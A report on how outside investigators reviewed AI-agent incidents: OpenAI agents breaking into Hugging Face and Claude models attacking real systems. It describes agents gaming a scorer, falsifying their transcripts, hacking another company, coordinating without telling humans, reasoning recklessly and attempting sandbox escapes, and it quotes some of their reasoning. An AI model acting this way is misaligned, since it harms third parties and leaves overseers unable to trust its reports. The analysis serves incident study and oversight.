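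AISI is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review, and Anthropic has published its own analysis of the same incident. Irregular described its own audit but named no outside reviewer. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers Anthropic's transcripts and staff, which may not be enough to establish how Irregular configured the network or what it told its other clients. Developers that still use Irregular's tests could make their next contract conditional on an outside inspection of the test environment.

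## Agreeing the terms of an outside investigation: scope, access and redaction

Outside investigators with no legal powers can examine only what a developer agrees to show them, so the agreement largely determines what their report can contain. METR and Redwood Research reached such an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues published the resulting report on 26 August. OpenAI had agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms, so outsiders can judge those as well as the findings.

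### The seven questions

The investigators agreed to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part in the attack, did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing, and did it intend them all for release?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were the agents' key actions, and in what order?
4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did the agents take active steps to conceal what they did?
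6. Did separate copies of the models collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test, ExploitGym, contribute to the behaviour?

The first six questions closely follow a post that METR had published on 28 July about how outsiders could investigate such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was a fair question because agents with impossible tasks had more reason to cheat. But the agreement left out another question from METR's post, about how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators could therefore examine how the test contributed to the behaviour, but had to stop whenever the evidence pointed to training. For example, one OpenAI researcher told them that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but they could not investigate whether this explained why the agents took orders from one another on the message board.

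They also could not assess:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, including whether its classifiers would have stopped the attack;
- how far the agents had compromised the systems they entered;
- how well OpenAI had investigated the incident, and whether its planned fixes would work;
- the training runs in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure;
- whether agents used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face;
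- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- whether OpenAI's Black Hat talk and technical report were accurate.

OpenAI drew on the investigators' work for its technical report, but the investigators did not see that report before it came out. Neither of the two documents of 26 August therefore confirms the other's accuracy.

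OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that the period began on 26 June because agents first became administrators of its package store that day, and ended on 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. Nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later, so the investigators had almost no direct evidence for the first 11 of the 18 days. They also had to rely on OpenAI's statement that no agent had become an administrator before 26 June.

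The end date weakened the evidence for the earlier days as well. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By then, agents had gained administrator rights over machines that ran the store, so they could have edited or deleted old messages. Wijk and colleagues thought this unlikely, but they had no transcripts from 19 July to check. The dates agreed for an investigation should run up to the day the developer preserved the evidence.

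The exclusion of other victims may have looked minor in August, but a month later OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity. The August report contained a small clue, since it omitted some of the search terms OpenAI had used to select transcripts because those terms named outside services not yet publicly connected with the incident.

A good argument for a narrow scope is that it let the investigators publish within four weeks of the agreement. A review of OpenAI's safeguards and training would have taken much longer. But a narrow first investigation is easier to defend if the developer commits to a second one.

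### Six days on site

OpenAI originally planned for the investigators to spend two days at its offices, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. It then invited them back for 5–6 August and 15–16 August. Over those six days, the three investigators could spend at most 18 person-days on site examining an incident that involved more than a thousand agents.

For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domains or of the flaws that the agents exploited. That kind of search finds the attackers but tends to miss agents that saw the message board and stayed out of the attack, so it is a bad basis for estimating how many joined in. After the investigators questioned the data in two successive drafts, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler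 search for any agent that had used the board. The two sets overlapped and totaled about 1,300 transcripts.

The improvement reflects well on OpenAI, but the investigators could only ask for it. If the company had kept to the original two days, the investigators would have based their published findings on about a fifth of the transcripts. An agreement could avoid this risk by letting the investigators write the search and entitling them to a second round of data if the first is incomplete.

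They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers about the agents' behaviour and how the company had put the datasets together. The scope covered the date 27 June, but not the on-call staff's decision that day to let a run continue.

Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model behind about 95% of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could not test explanations of the model's behaviour by running it. OpenAI could have offered supervised runs in a sealed environment. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure directly and had to ask for each dataset. They saw no sign that OpenAI had redacted the transcripts, but they relied on its assurance that it had not.

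METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. It estimated that this used about $400,000 in API credits. That is a large sum for six days, but it is small compared with the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August it had raised over six months, so money is unlikely to have been a source of pressure here.

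The investigators depended on OpenAI for practical help. Sol's cyber classifiers interfered with their analysis at first, so OpenAI had to provide a version of the model without them. It also raised their usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million by the third visit. A developer that wanted to obstruct an investigation could leave such limits in place, so the agreement should specify them.

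### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI also had the right to redact any information that was not already public. Almost everything the investigators saw was non-public, so in principle OpenAI could have removed nearly all of the report's substance without needing a formal veto.

OpenAI used its right to redact fairly sparingly. The redactions that Wijk and colleagues noted include some figures about the transcripts, part of one agent's name, and some context about how OpenAI had trained and used the research model. The context about training and use matters most to a reader who wants to know whether other models might behave the same way, but that question was already outside the investigation's scope.

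OpenAI also allowed the investigators to publish only thirty excerpts of raw chain of thought, citing intellectual property. Their private report to the company had contained more than 100. In the published version they paraphrased some of the others, marking each paraphrase with curly brackets and adding angle brackets where they were unsure what the agent had meant. This is a good convention because it shows readers which words came from the model. Still, much of the report concerns the agents' motives, and a paraphrase loses the hesitation or excitement in the original. The limit also seems a little inconsistent with OpenAI's companion post, published the same day, which quoted the models' reasoning at length. Investigators who have to accept a limit should at least ask to choose the excerpts themselves.

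The report opens with what METR calls a redaction summary statement, an assurance that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. Without such a statement, readers could not tell a lightly redacted report from one that had lost its main findings. But the investigators alone judged what was important, and the statement covers only material they saw and then had to remove. It does not cover transcripts that OpenAI never handed over, or facts that mattered to the public but had no bearing on the seven questions.

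It also doesn't cover changes short of redaction. OpenAI commented on drafts, and the investigators made corrections and adjusted the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Some of this is ordinary fact-checking, but changes to emphasis and tone are different because a developer has an interest in how serious an incident sounds. METR could publish the developer's comments alongside the report, as some scientific journals do with referees' comments.

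### CrowdStrike's role

OpenAI says CrowdStrike, a security company its lawyers had retained, also helped it validate its own findings. A security firm is well placed to check things that METR and Redwood Research had to leave out, such as how far the agents got into OpenAI's systems and whether they still had access.

CrowdStrike does not appear to have published any findings, and OpenAI has not said which of its own findings the firm confirmed. The public doesn't know what dates CrowdStrike covered, what logs it saw or whether it disagreed with anything. Its work may well have been thorough, and perhaps more useful to OpenAI's engineers than the public report was. But readers should treat the validation as OpenAI's claim and not count CrowdStrike as another source alongside METR and Redwood Research.

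### METR's terms at Anthropic

METR's terms vary between investigations. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which gave the companies no right to approve publication. But in June, OpenAI required that its communications and legal team approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that has accepted good terms once may not offer them again, so readers need to check the terms of each report.

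This is particularly confusing with Anthropic, because METR did several pieces of work there in autumn 2026, under different terms and with overlapping dates.

The closest counterpart to the investigation at OpenAI is METR's ongoing investigation of the incidents in which Claude models reached real systems. An eight-week agreement from September gives METR access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff.

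METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the report's internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but wrote that they had changed none of their conclusions.

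Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限*, 2026). Anthropic pays METR nothing for the work and encourages its own employees to share information with the team. Boero stressed in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

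The new terms announced on 15 October did not govern the review published on 20 October. Jurkovic and colleagues explained that METR had engaged them before the announcement and that they did not have the access it described. They expected different terms to govern future work.

On 5 November, METR published a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It is about how much AI is speeding up the company's research, not about an incident, but its redactions are relevant here. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely.

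Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's study took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and included about fifteen interviews. That is nearly 140 working days of staff time, more than seven times the maximum the investigators had on site at OpenAI.

METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). According to Brinsa (2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), METR worked from records and interviews, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. He adds that METR never asked to try the unreleased models, so Anthropic did not refuse such a request.

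The November assessment probably did not follow the October terms either. METR's staff had started two months before the announcement, and Anthropic could redact anything non-public, whereas press reports in October described a power over only certain findings. The heavy redactions are therefore not yet proof that the October terms have failed.

| Work | What METR could examine | Developer's power over publication | What appeared |
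|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face incident (agreed 29 July) | About 1,300 transcripts, a copy of the main message board, nine researchers | Redaction of anything non-public; limit of thirty raw reasoning excerpts | Report of 26 August, with no important redactions beyond those it notes |
| Anthropic, incident agreement (September, eight weeks) | Anthropic's transcripts and staff | Unclear | Apparently nothing by 5 December |
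| Anthropic, review of a Risk Report section (engaged before 15 October) | The internal Risk Report only | Veto, and redaction of any part | Review of 20 October, with no redactions |
| Anthropic, employee-like access (announced 15 October) | Internal tools and systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk assessors see them | No veto; redaction of certain sensitive findings | No report clearly under these terms yet |
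| Anthropic, research acceleration (12 August to 29 October) | Internal data on unreleased models, about fifteen interviews | Redaction of anything non-public | Assessment of 5 November, without most of the most informative evidence |

The review conducted under the harshest terms in the table had no redactions, while the report with the most missing evidence was produced under milder terms. This is probably because the October reviewers drew on a single document, whereas the November assessment relied on training data and benchmark scores that competitors would find useful. Readers need a redaction statement to learn what the developer removed, because the formal terms show only what it could have removed.

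METR's November statement about Anthropic is more informative than the OpenAI one. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Incident investigators should publish a similar table, because readers who know that network logs exist, for example, can ask for them later.

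Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted material had commercial value and that rival developers could use it to speed up their own work, Brinsa reports. METR recorded this reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". McCandlish's argument is somewhat persuasive for a study of research speed. It would be much weaker for an incident report, since a rival would learn little about training from knowing when an agent entered someone's database.

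Even a heavily redacted report can correct a developer's public claims. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report and was able to reveal that it was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it admitted that the true figure might plausibly be higher. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

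### Whether METR's incident report has appeared

METR does not seem to have published its report on Anthropic's incidents by 5 December. Its home page that day featured the Hugging Face investigation and the November assessment but nothing on the Claude incidents, and its list of updates from 23 November has no such report either. Neither page is conclusive, because the home page shows only selected work and the list of updates also leaves out the Hugging Face report, which does exist.

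If the eight weeks began in September, they ended by 25 November. A few weeks of drafting and review after that would be normal, so the absence of a report in early December is no sign of a dispute. It is unclear how much Anthropic will be able to remove from the report, because the agreement predates the October announcement.

Until the report appears, outsiders have to rely mainly on Anthropic's own account of the incidents. OpenAI's terms were restrictive, but an outside report was completed under them within a month.

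### The dispute over independence

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators continuing access to the company and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR is not a meaningful check because it is not meaningfully independent, is understaffed, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. These objections also apply to OpenAI's terms, the last more strongly.

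METR has written that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who generally have a conflict of interest if they have lived with or dated the people they audit. METR looks much more independent financially. According to IT之家, it takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. Friendships are harder to regulate in a field this small, but METR could require its investigators to declare them for each incident.

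The staffing objection is hard to dispute in OpenAI's case. Three people could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge delegating much of the analysis to AI agents.

The biggest weakness is OpenAI's authority over the terms of the investigation. It chose the dates, kept its safeguards out of scope, selected the first transcripts, decided whether the investigators could come back, and could redact anything non-public. An accountant who let a client make all of these choices would not call the result an audit. On this view, even completely honest investigators could not produce an independent report, because OpenAI had decided what they would investigate.

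This is right about the scope but overstated about the findings. The investigators told OpenAI twice that its data had gaps and got better data. They also published the number of agents involved, which OpenAI's technical report left out, and gave a different account of the agents' motive. A company that fully controlled the investigation would probably have prevented both.

METR's answer to the wider criticism is that developers can refuse an outside investigation. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew their work might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected judgment calls they made in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their substantive claims. The admission is unusually candid, and the problem is real, since harsh terms or a harsh report could leave the public with no outside account. But readers can't tell which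 judgment calls this concern affected, or whether a less accommodating team would have worded the findings more severely.

So far, there is little sign that the August report has deterred developers from working with METR. Anthropic widened METR's access in October. That month, METR also published the results of a three-week stress test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee found new vulnerabilities. Both companies already worked with METR, so these cases are weak evidence about developers that have never let outsiders in. Even so, METR could probably ask for more without driving developers away.

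Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. The OpenAI investigation is particularly hard to repeat because no second team can rerun the analysis unless OpenAI gives it the same transcripts. An agreement could require the developer to keep the full dataset and offer it to another qualified team if anyone disputes the findings.

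### Compulsory investigations on the model of air accidents

One proposal would take these choices away from developers by making investigations compulsory, as they are after air accidents. Under international rules, the country where an airliner crashes must ensure that the crash is investigated, whatever the airline wants. In the United States, the investigator is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that sets the scope itself and can issue subpoenas.

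Aviation practice also partly addresses METR's worry about cooperation. The airline and the manufacturer take part in an NTSB investigation because the agency needs their expertise. They may propose findings, but the agency writes the conclusions. American law bars the use of the agency's final report in civil suits for damages, so a company has less to lose by being frank. OpenAI had no such protection when it invited METR in.

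Chains of thought could be handled like cockpit recordings. The NTSB is not allowed to release the audio, but it decides which parts bear on the accident and publishes a transcript of them. A similar rule for AI would protect developers' secrets without setting a fixed quota of excerpts.

A body with these powers could have asked OpenAI about the warnings in May and June. It could also have investigated Irregular's faulty test environment once, on behalf of every developer whose models escaped from it. METR cannot do that through an agreement with Anthropic alone.

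The comparison with air-accident investigation has weaknesses. Unlike a plane crash, a breach may stay hidden in a developer's logs for months, so compulsory investigations would need a reporting duty much wider than California's. Many people with the skills to investigate work at developers or at small groups like METR, and a new agency would have to hire or contract them. It is also less clear which country should lead the investigation when agents running on one company's servers attack systems in several countries. Full air-accident investigations often take a year or more, so quick voluntary ones like METR's would still be useful.

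Aviation rules also require airliners to carry flight recorders. An AI investigation agency would need a similar rule requiring developers to preserve transcripts, network logs and compromised machines, because a subpoena cannot recover what a developer has deleted.

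## Analysing the evidence: what the agents did and why

Investigators need to know what is missing from a developer's records before drawing conclusions from them. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues found that the first transcripts OpenAI gave them contained only about 30% of the agents' activity on the attack, and this changed the investigation.

### How much the records covered

The investigators' copy of the main message board had about 1.2 million entries. About 87% were fragments of files, which agents had to split because each entry could hold only a short text. The investigators counted about 63,000 ordinary messages and 5,855 files. They decoded 4,489 of the files but looked inside far fewer.

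The same part of OpenAI's package store held another 18.8 million entries without the prefix that agents used to mark a message. An OpenAI researcher helped the investigators check these entries, which did not look like deliberate communication. Most seemed to come from agents trying to cheat on hacking tasks in other ways. Under 5% looked like ordinary use of the store.

The investigators tested how complete the first 285 or so transcripts were by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those fifteen to an agent. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them.

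In mid-August, OpenAI supplied a larger set of transcripts, 1,074 from its research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators drew another 100 messages and reran the test on all 1,300 or so transcripts, with the results below.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
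| Found the agent, but a reset of its machine had erased the action | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found an agent whose script probably sent the message | 1 |
| Found no author | 1 |

The table's rows add up to 101. Wijk and colleagues write that they traced six messages to an agent without finding the action, and with that figure the total would be 100. The table may count one message twice, because it came from a script that kept running after its agent's transcript ended.

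If the investigators did trace 99 of 100 messages, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share written by agents in the dataset runs from 94.6% to just under 100%. For messages that a transcript also shows being written, 93 of 100 gives an interval of 86.1% to 97.1%. The investigators may be right that the agents in their dataset produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity, but this sample alone doesn't quite support that figure.

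The test sampled only the main board, and OpenAI estimates that up to 5% of the agents' communication through the package store happened elsewhere in the store. The test also could not reveal a missing agent that had read the board without posting. An AI agent did the tracing, and its instructions to try creative methods if it failed at first could encourage false matches. This matters less for the 93 messages where it found the exact action, because a person can check those quickly.

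The transcripts also did not record when each action happened. The investigators estimated the times from the moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times one by one and estimating each. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. Clock readings tend to cluster, so the test is a poor guide to accuracy in stretches with few readings. Errors there may be larger, which matters to anyone using the report to establish which of two agents did something first.

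### Falsified records

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified records of the agents' own actions, showing commands or results that differed from what really happened. The agents did this to convince the test's automated scorer that they had captured their flags by the permitted method. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious trials, and wherever they saw an agent reason about altering its transcript, it was trying to fool the scorer, not a person.

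An investigator can therefore no longer treat a transcript as proof that a command ran. The transcript does show the agent preparing to falsify the record, so a careful reader can mark the point after which entries must be confirmed against records on a machine the agent could not alter.

The 96 cases are a minimum, because the search missed at least one known case, by the agent that had founded the board. The investigators acknowledge that sufficiently skilful tampering might leave no trace, but they think it unlikely that this happened. They would expect to find cases of intermediate severity between the crude trials and a perfect forgery, and they found none. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the search would have recognised such cases.

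A separate search found no evidence that the agents also manipulated their chain of thought to fool the scorer. The investigators are not sure why, but suggest that OpenAI's practice of trying not to train on the chain of thought may have made agents unconcerned about who read it. This finding makes the chain of thought somewhat better evidence, though it is still not a complete record.

Names on the board were unreliable too, because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent apologised for accidentally posting as another and triggering an action. Agents then began signing messages cryptographically, and by the end of the day 19 of them had sent 429 signed messages. To identify the author of any of the tens of thousands of earlier messages, an investigator has to find the transcript in which an agent wrote it.

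### Why AI did most of the reading

To read every transcript, three investigators with six days on site would each have had to read about 72 a day. About 1,000 of the transcripts arrived only for the last two-day visit, so each investigator would have had to read roughly 170 a day during that visit. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. A person reading ordinary English at a normal speed would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens.

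The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They wrote twelve questions, such as whether an agent had attacked Hugging Face or tried to deceive a person. Sol went through every transcript with each question, picked out relevant passages and scored them from 1 to 5. Other Sol agents then read the highest-scoring passages and some chosen at random, and wrote up what they found. The write-ups came to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to read much of the material on team structures and joint projects.

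The AI readers made mistakes that a competent person probably would not have made. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed all the falsified records. Results also depended heavily on how a question was worded. A strict version of one question gave a figure of at least 20% for agents interested in altering their transcripts, while earlier, looser versions gave about 50%.

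Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled it as routine diagnostics. The Sol agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that the label was deceptive. When the investigators had a second Sol agent review the episode, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

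Anthropic measured a similar effect in the monitor that had accepted Claude Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation. The monitor flagged about 1% of the agent's actions when it could read the agent's reasoning, but about 50% when it could not. As a low-effort check, investigators could have an AI model review each transcript with and without the agent's reasoning, then examine the passages where the two assessments differ.

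Using Sol was a particular weakness because about 5% of the attacking agents ran on it. A model that joined in an attack may be inclined to excuse it, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them. They noticed no lies but were not confident they would have caught any. Sending the transcripts to another developer's model would have shown OpenAI's raw reasoning data to a competitor, but OpenAI could have run a freely downloadable model on its own machines, at least to reread a sample.

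Some of the investigators' findings depend on Sol more than others. They counted the messages with simple text searches, which anyone with the data could repeat. The figure of about 700 attackers depends on Sol's classification of each transcript, but an attack on a company's servers is fairly easy to recognise. The findings about motive depend most on Sol's judgment, so people should read a random sample of transcripts in full and publish how often they disagree with the model.

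### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Sol tagged the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack between about 8 and 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July, the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason in the agent's chain of thought | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
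| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. The tags alone are weak evidence for this, since nearly as many agents were also looking for solutions or other agents' records. When Sol chose one main reason for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these choices carefully. They also think the two reasons often overlapped, because an agent might want another agent's record to learn how the scorer had treated it.

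The agents' existing knowledge is better evidence. Within hours of the board's creation, they had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task without solving it. They had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check their method, so they did not submit these answers. A stolen answer key would have been of little use to them, but they might have learned how to pass the check from the scorer's code. The agents attacked another company to get past this check, which OpenAI had not included in the test.

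Wanting a better score does not explain all of the agents' behaviour. Some risked or gave up their own tasks to get information for the others. One had a large budget left but eventually decided to end its run early for an experiment on the scorer, reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Others joined whichever project was under way without much thought about whether it would help them. OpenAI's training in collaboration might explain this, but it was outside the investigators' scope.

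The agents often knew that they were doing something unauthorised. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one. Yet agents did sometimes observe limits, even while using stolen access. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset through a hacked machine, another vetoed it as social engineering, and the first agent accepted this.

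The two models may also have differed in how readily they joined the attack. Sol accounted for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the board (10%), but only about 5% of the attackers. These figures imply that about 35 of the 122 Sol agents attacked Hugging Face (29%), compared with about 665 of the research model's 1,074 (62%). The figures are rounded, and the Sol agents may have had smaller budgets or arrived at different times. But if the gap is real, the impossible tasks cannot fully explain why agents attacked, because both models faced the same test.

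### Anthropic's change of diagnosis

Anthropic could rerun its models, so it could test explanations that the investigators at OpenAI could only infer from the records. In July it described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, on the grounds that Claude attacked real systems because it thought they were simulated. On 31 August, Anthropic still blamed operational security, but it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions.

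By September, Anthropic was calling the problems "biased reasoning", meaning interpreting evidence selectively to justify continuing, and "recklessness", meaning pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. The company admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. The new description also affects who has to fix the problem, because disconnecting the test from the internet would address an operational failure but not change how the model reasons.

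Anthropic used five methods, which provide different kinds of evidence about belief and intent.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | The reasons the model wrote down at the time | Whether those reasons caused the action, or what the model left out |
| Pausing a transcript to ask the model questions | Whether its account changes with the question | Which account, if any, it held before anyone asked |
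| Resampling | Whether different evidence changes the action | What the model believed, or how it would act from a fresh start |
| Interpretability (examining activity inside the model) | Hints of something the model did not write | Whether the tool describes them correctly, or whether they affected the action |
| Simulated replication | How often a model acts harmfully in a chosen scenario | How often it would do so on real systems |

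To test whether Mythos 5 had judged the evidence fairly, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies thought that 79% did. During the incident, the model had clearly identified incoming evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. The method explains part of this gap, because the copies were asked directly and the original model was not. But after 72% of its actions, the original model judged that the evidence belonged to a simulation.

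Anthropic found a similar pattern when it paused the transcript and questioned Mythos 5. Shortly after the model decided to publish its malicious package, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in up to 88% of its answers. Fewer than 200 actions later, it did so in about 15%, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing despite a risk it had just admitted, the model withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1–2% or less when questioned.

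These answers contradict one another, so they cannot all be honest reports of what the model believed. They do not show that it lied during the incident, because a model can produce a new justification when questioned.

### What changed the models' behaviour

The resampling experiments are the best evidence for recklessness. Anthropic returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The model then said the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of reruns.

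This fits the ordinary meaning of recklessness, which is going ahead despite a known risk. It is much weaker evidence that the model intended to harm anyone, because the model stopped attacking once it could no longer doubt that the target was real.

Mythos 5 also seemed to keep going because of its own recent activity. A reminder to stay within the named targets stopped the model in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when three more turns followed it. A warning in the opening prompt may therefore have little effect hundreds of actions later.

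Anthropic's research model looked better in the original record because it stopped when it recognised a real company. But when Anthropic reran it from that point for up to ten actions at a time, it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each set of ten actions, it would have about a 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions. If its choices were closely linked, it might never stop. Either way, an investigator who had only the original transcript would probably have judged the model too favourably.

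Claude Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. It already knew that its target was a real company, so adding a record of the company's age made no difference, and it engaged with the site in about two-thirds of reruns with or without the record. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, mostly harmless browsing, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 had wrongly assumed that it had permission. The July explanation, that the models attacked because they thought the targets were simulated, was therefore wrong for Opus 4.7, and its chain of thought alone was enough to show this.

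The interpretability results add little. One tool turns a model's internal activity into sentences. At 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where Mythos 5 had called the environment simulated, those sentences contained signs that it was real. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same signs appear when the environment really is simulated. Anthropic warns that the tool's output can be fabricated, and calls these results inconclusive on their own.

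Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders for all this work, as the investigators at OpenAI did. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect both sides of a comparison similarly. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript, which outsiders can use to check its reading of the chain of thought but not its interpretability results.

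### Simulated replications

Resampling starts partway through a run, often after the model has already misbehaved. To see what models would do from the beginning, Anthropic built a simulated hacking test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into someone else's system. Mythos 5 did at least one of these in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

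The gap between Mythos 5 and the two newer models is too large to be chance, but the percentages are not estimates of how often the models would attack real systems. An AI auditor ran the scenario and tried to provoke bad behaviour. The models also caused severe harm only when they believed, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. An honest model could reasonably do things in a simulation that it would refuse to do elsewhere. Anthropic still finds the results worrying, because a model that relaxes its standards in a simulation is dangerous if it cannot reliably recognise one.

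The newer models aren't better than every older one, either. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 caused severe harm in only 21% and 22% of runs. Another set of simulations tested whether models would try to break out of a sandbox during ordinary coding work. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to try, but its own chart shows 59% for Mythos 5 and 70% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The newest models did clearly better in that test, with Opus 5 trying in 15% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

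### What training may have contributed

Anthropic found no single cause of Mythos 5's behaviour. It did find training tasks in which the model excused reckless acts on the grounds that the website or program was simulated, which was true in those tasks. They made up only about 0.025% of training episodes. Anthropic suggests that models trained mostly in simulations may learn to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

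One of Anthropic's training decisions probably made the problem worse. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not finish. It released the version without them because staff found it more usable and its safety scores were only slightly worse. It now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through training and trained it further with a broader set of such tasks. The resulting model averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale where 10 is the worst, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The comparison used only twelve scenarios and an AI grader, but it is more direct evidence about cause than anything in the incident transcripts.

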